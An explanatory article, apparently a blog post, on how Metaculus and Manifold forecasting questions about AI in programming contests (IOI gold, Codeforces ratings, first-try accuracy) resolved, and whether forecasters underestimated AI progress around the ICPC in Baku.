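The results in Baku do not appear to have settled any question on Metaculus or Manifold, two websites where the public forecasts events. Neither site seems to have had a question about AI at the ICPC. The closest question, about a gold medal at the IOI, had resolved seven months earlier.

### The record before Baku

In February 2022 DeepMind announced that its system AlphaCode was about as good as the median human competitor in programming contests. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's system was still only around the middle of the field at the 2024 IOI, though that field is much stronger. The system, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, according to an OpenAI statement that the user sberens posted on Codeforces. It had the same ten hours and 50 submissions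 per problem as the contestants.

OpenAI's system scored 213 points, four short of a bronze medal. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a paper that compares AI scores with human medal thresholds, gives the 2024 cut-offs as 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used test cases and a learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. Choosing at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold.

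One Codeforces user wrote that this was more than they had expected to see within four years. Another doubted that "this particular type of AI" could become a grandmaster, a Codeforces title that starts at a rating of 2400. The second user argued that hard problems need several reasoning steps, and that the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts.

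Three months later OpenAI announced o3, with a Codeforces rating of 2727. The doubter had conceded that a different kind of AI might succeed, and o3, unlike o1-ioi, did not need hand-written selection strategies.

In July 2025 an OpenAI model ran for ten hours without human help and came second in AtCoder's heuristic final, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI's system ranked sixth at the IOI that summer, behind five of the 330 human contestants. A forecaster in August 2025 could therefore have expected a gold-medal score in Baku, but had no example of an AI beating every human at a major contest of this kind.

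### The questions on the forecasting sites

The one ICPC question that turns up on Metaculus is about geography. Metaculus' *Will the 2026 ICPC World Finals be held in China?* (2025) had ten forecasters and stood at 50 per cent. The main questions about AI in programming contests concern the IOI, Codeforces and a general measure of coding ability:

| Question | Site | Outcome | Did Baku matter? |
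| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When will an AI win IOI gold? | Metaculus | 3 February 2025 | No, already resolved |
| Will an AI win IOI gold before 2025? | Manifold | No | No, deadline had passed |
| Will an AI win IOI gold before 2026? | Manifold | Yes, on 18 April 2025 | No, already resolved |
| When will an AI solve over 80% of competition-level problems on its first try? | Metaculus | Still open in October 2025 | Relevant, but did not settle it |
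| Will an AI win a Codeforces contest in 2024? | Metaculus | No | No, deadline had passed |
| Will an AI exceed the best human Codeforces rating by the end of 2025? | Manifold | Unclear | Relevant, but could not settle it |

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. On Manifold, users bet with play money, and the market price serves as the forecast. On both sites, a question's resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it, matter as much as its title.

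### Gold at the IOI

Metaculus' question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* opened in September 2022 and attracted 42 forecasters. Their last median was 28 November 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the median and 26 days before the start of that range.

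A trader quoted the full criteria in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a market with a deadline of 1 January 2025. The AI did not have to enter the contest. It had to earn a gold-medal score on the most recent IOI problems, within these limits:

- five hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power
- at most 50 submissions per problem, with limited feedback
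- no internet access
- no access to the problems beforehand, including in training data

The criteria also said that the result should be "reasonably verifiable". They did not require an independent organisation to run or supervise the test.

The resolution was probably based on OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), published the same month. It reports that an early version of o3 scored 395.64 points on the 2024 IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI said the model's training data predated the contest, and the company also checked for leaked problems. An unofficial test five months after the event could qualify because the 2024 IOI was still the most recent one. The same test could not have qualified in September 2025, after the 2025 IOI had taken place.

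The submission limit had already mattered in 2024. o1-ioi scored 362.14 points, enough for gold, but it made 10,000 submissions per problem when the rules allowed 50. A Manifold trader asked whether a gold won this way would count, and another pointed to the limit in reply.

The market with the 2025 deadline resolved "no" because no members of the public got access to OpenAI's o3 in time to test it. The market's price was about 40 per cent at one point and under 10 per cent in November and early December 2024. After OpenAI then announced o3, one trader kept a bet on "yes" in the hope of such access, but gave up. About a month after the market resolved, the Metaculus question resolved on what was probably the same model.

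The rules dated the achievement by when the model was evaluated, not when it was released. If OpenAI ran its IOI test in December 2024, a strict reading might have favoured "yes", but outsiders could not learn of the result until OpenAI published it.

Traders were also slow to notice the answer. The same question on Manifold, with a deadline one year later, resolved "yes" only on 18 April 2025. A user who linked to the paper was disappointed that nobody on the site had spotted it sooner. A third version, with a 2027 deadline, still stood at 86 per cent that month (Manifold), although its rules tied it to the Metaculus question, which had resolved to February.

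One reason for the delay may be that publicly available models were much weaker. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, from June 2025, the best of three such models scored 138 points on the 2024 IOI problems, well below bronze. The paper's test differed from OpenAI's, so the gap in scores does not reflect only the difference between the models.

### Over 80 per cent on the first try

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) coding problems "on its first try" sounds like a question that Baku might have settled. OpenAI's system had its first submission accepted on 11 of 12 problems, or 92 per cent. Yet the question was still open afterwards, and its median had moved later:

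| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Early July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 7 November 2029 |
| Later in July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 12 November 2029 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 |

The forecast for October is from a Metaculus page that was showing news from 11 October, so its lower-quartile date had probably already passed. Some of the 141 forecasters may have thought that an AI had met the criteria without anyone reporting it. More likely, many had not updated their old forecasts.

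The question's benchmark is probably APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. UK Government BEIS's *APPS* describes a test set of 1,000 introductory problems, 3,000 at interview level and 1,000 at "competition level", a phrase the question also uses. Another Metaculus question names APPS and asks about "top-1 accuracy", the share of problems a model solves with a single program. If the 80 per cent question uses the same measure, the Baku result does not count towards it, for two reasons.

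The problems were different. OpenAI's models could also write several programs, run them and choose the most promising one as their first submission, while a top-1 score allows only one program per problem. At the 2024 IOI, choosing well among its candidate programs raised o1-ioi's score from 156 points to 213.

Twelve problems are also too few to establish a success rate above 80 per cent. If a system has exactly an 80 per cent chance on each problem, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least 11 out of 12 is:

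12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² ≈ 0.27

Such a system would match OpenAI's record more than a quarter of the time. The Baku problems were probably much harder than the average APPS problem, though, so the result is good evidence that OpenAI's models could have passed the threshold. Someone would still have to run the test and publish the score.

That may take a while. The other question, which Metaculus opened in 2022, covers the introductory problems, the easiest part of APPS. It closed in September 2025 and was still unresolved in June 2026. Developers have little reason to report scores on an old test that is easy for their models, so a forecasting question can stay unresolved long after models have gained the ability it covers.

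### Winning on Codeforces

*Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) was a Metaculus question with 489 forecasters, far more than the one about the IOI, partly because it belonged to a yearly prediction contest. The community prediction was 0.8 per cent, and the question resolved "no" on 5 January 2025. The forecast still looks sound in hindsight, since o3's rating of 2727 at the end of 2024 was 1,258 points below the best human's 3985. Under the standard Elo formula, on which Codeforces ratings are modelled, a player that far behind has about one chance in 1,400 of finishing ahead of the higher-rated player.

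Some Manifold traders nevertheless expected AI to close this gap within a year. The market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* would resolve yes if an AI laboratory announced and verified a rating above 3985 by 31 December 2025. The market's probability was 69 per cent in early January, when it had three traders, and 42 per cent at the end of the month (Manifold). It was 68 per cent in April (listed beside a related Manifold market, *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*). By July, with 25 traders, it had fallen to 25 per cent.

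It is unclear how the market resolved. The Baku score could not have settled it, because an ICPC result does not produce a Codeforces rating. The market could have resolved "no" even if a laboratory had a strong enough model in September 2025, because the laboratory might not have measured or announced the model's rating.

Stricter rules widen this gap between what a model can do and what counts towards a market's result. Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* required a fully automated agent that reads problems from Codeforces and submits solutions there, using at most $80 worth of resources per contest. The market's creator set the limit to exclude systems like AlphaCode, whose heavy use of computing power he or she compared to a large team of humans. The market resolves to the percentage of people rated below the best such agent. In June 2025 the creator added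 that if nobody could find a qualifying agent on Codeforces, the result for that period would be 0 per cent. OpenAI's perfect score in Baku would not count, because the system did not compete on Codeforces and its cost is unknown.

### Predictions by individuals

In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth in the world among competitive programmers, a later one around 10,000th and o3 175th. He said an internal model ranked about 50th and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

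Altman did not say how to test this prediction. The ranking of 175th suggests he meant Codeforces ratings, and the contest in Baku did not produce one. If first place at a major contest is enough, the prediction came true in September. But the contestants in Baku were students, and humans had beaten OpenAI's systems at AtCoder and the IOI earlier that summer. OpenAI's first clear win over the best individual programmers came at AtCoder in July 2026, about half a year after the date Altman had predicted.

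Psyho, who beat OpenAI's system at AtCoder in 2025, made a better prediction. When Devlin (2025) asked about the chance that no human would win the title again, in the Guardian article *Humans are still better at competitive coding than AI*, Psyho answered, "That's probable." The following year, OpenAI's system beat every human in both divisions, but this was in an exhibition match, so a human could still take the official title. Understanding AI now predicts that people will not have another realistic chance of beating the top AI models at a programming contest.

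OpenAI's staff were less accurate about the company's own plans. Mostafa Rohaninejad called the ICPC a fitting conclusion to its run of contests, and Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, thought the company would probably stop entering them. Ten months after Baku, OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals, and The Decoder wrote that the 2026 IOI was likely to be next. Tworek's expectation was wrong, though he had qualified it with "probably".

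In response to the Baku announcements, a user in the Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings offered to bet $100 in cryptocurrency that within a year an AI would beat Gennadii Korotkevich, known on the site as "tourist", in three out of ten Division 1 rounds, the site's contests for its stronger members. Korotkevich was on the ITMO team that solved every problem in 2015. Other readers voted the comment down, and nobody accepted the bet in the thread.

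The claim was weaker than it may sound, because an AI that beat Korotkevich in only 30 per cent of rounds would have about a 62 per cent chance of winning at least three out of ten. The offer also left open how to choose the ten rounds and whether a company's private simulation would count. OpenAI won at AtCoder in July 2026, before the year was up, and the human runner-up there used the name "tour1st". Even if that was Korotkevich, one AtCoder final would not count as three Codeforces rounds. The bet has no outcome because nobody took it and no rules were agreed.

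### Were forecasters too slow?

No forecast of the Baku result itself is on record, so there is no way to tell whether forecasters underestimated it. Three months before the contest, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* predicted gold-medal performance at the IOI and ICPC "in the near future", but it gave no date or probability.

Forecasters expected AI to reach IOI gold later than it did, though the size of their error depends on what evidence is accepted. The median forecast was almost ten months later than the date Metaculus used, which was based on a company's own test of an unreleased model. It was about four months later than OpenAI's gold-level score during the 2025 IOI itself.

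Requiring methods that outsiders could reproduce would reduce it further. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., October 2025) reported a gold-level score on that year's IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. The paper noted that earlier claims of gold often rested on undisclosed methods. Its result came less than two months before the forecasters' median date.

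One late forecast is little evidence of a general bias, but an older analysis found a similar pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set of 111. Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, but Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined. Most of the tournament's forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how well people have predicted reasoning models.

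The other contest forecasts with known outcomes do not show that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The 0.8 per cent for a Codeforces win in 2024 was justified, and in July 2025 Manifold traders gave AI a 25 per cent chance of beating the humans at that month's AtCoder finals, where OpenAI came second. The April 2025 price for a superhuman Codeforces rating may even have been too optimistic. The 80 per cent question has not yet been resolved. Its October median of May 2027 could still prove technically correct if no one publishes a qualifying score before then, even though AI systems had probably reached that level by the Baku contest.
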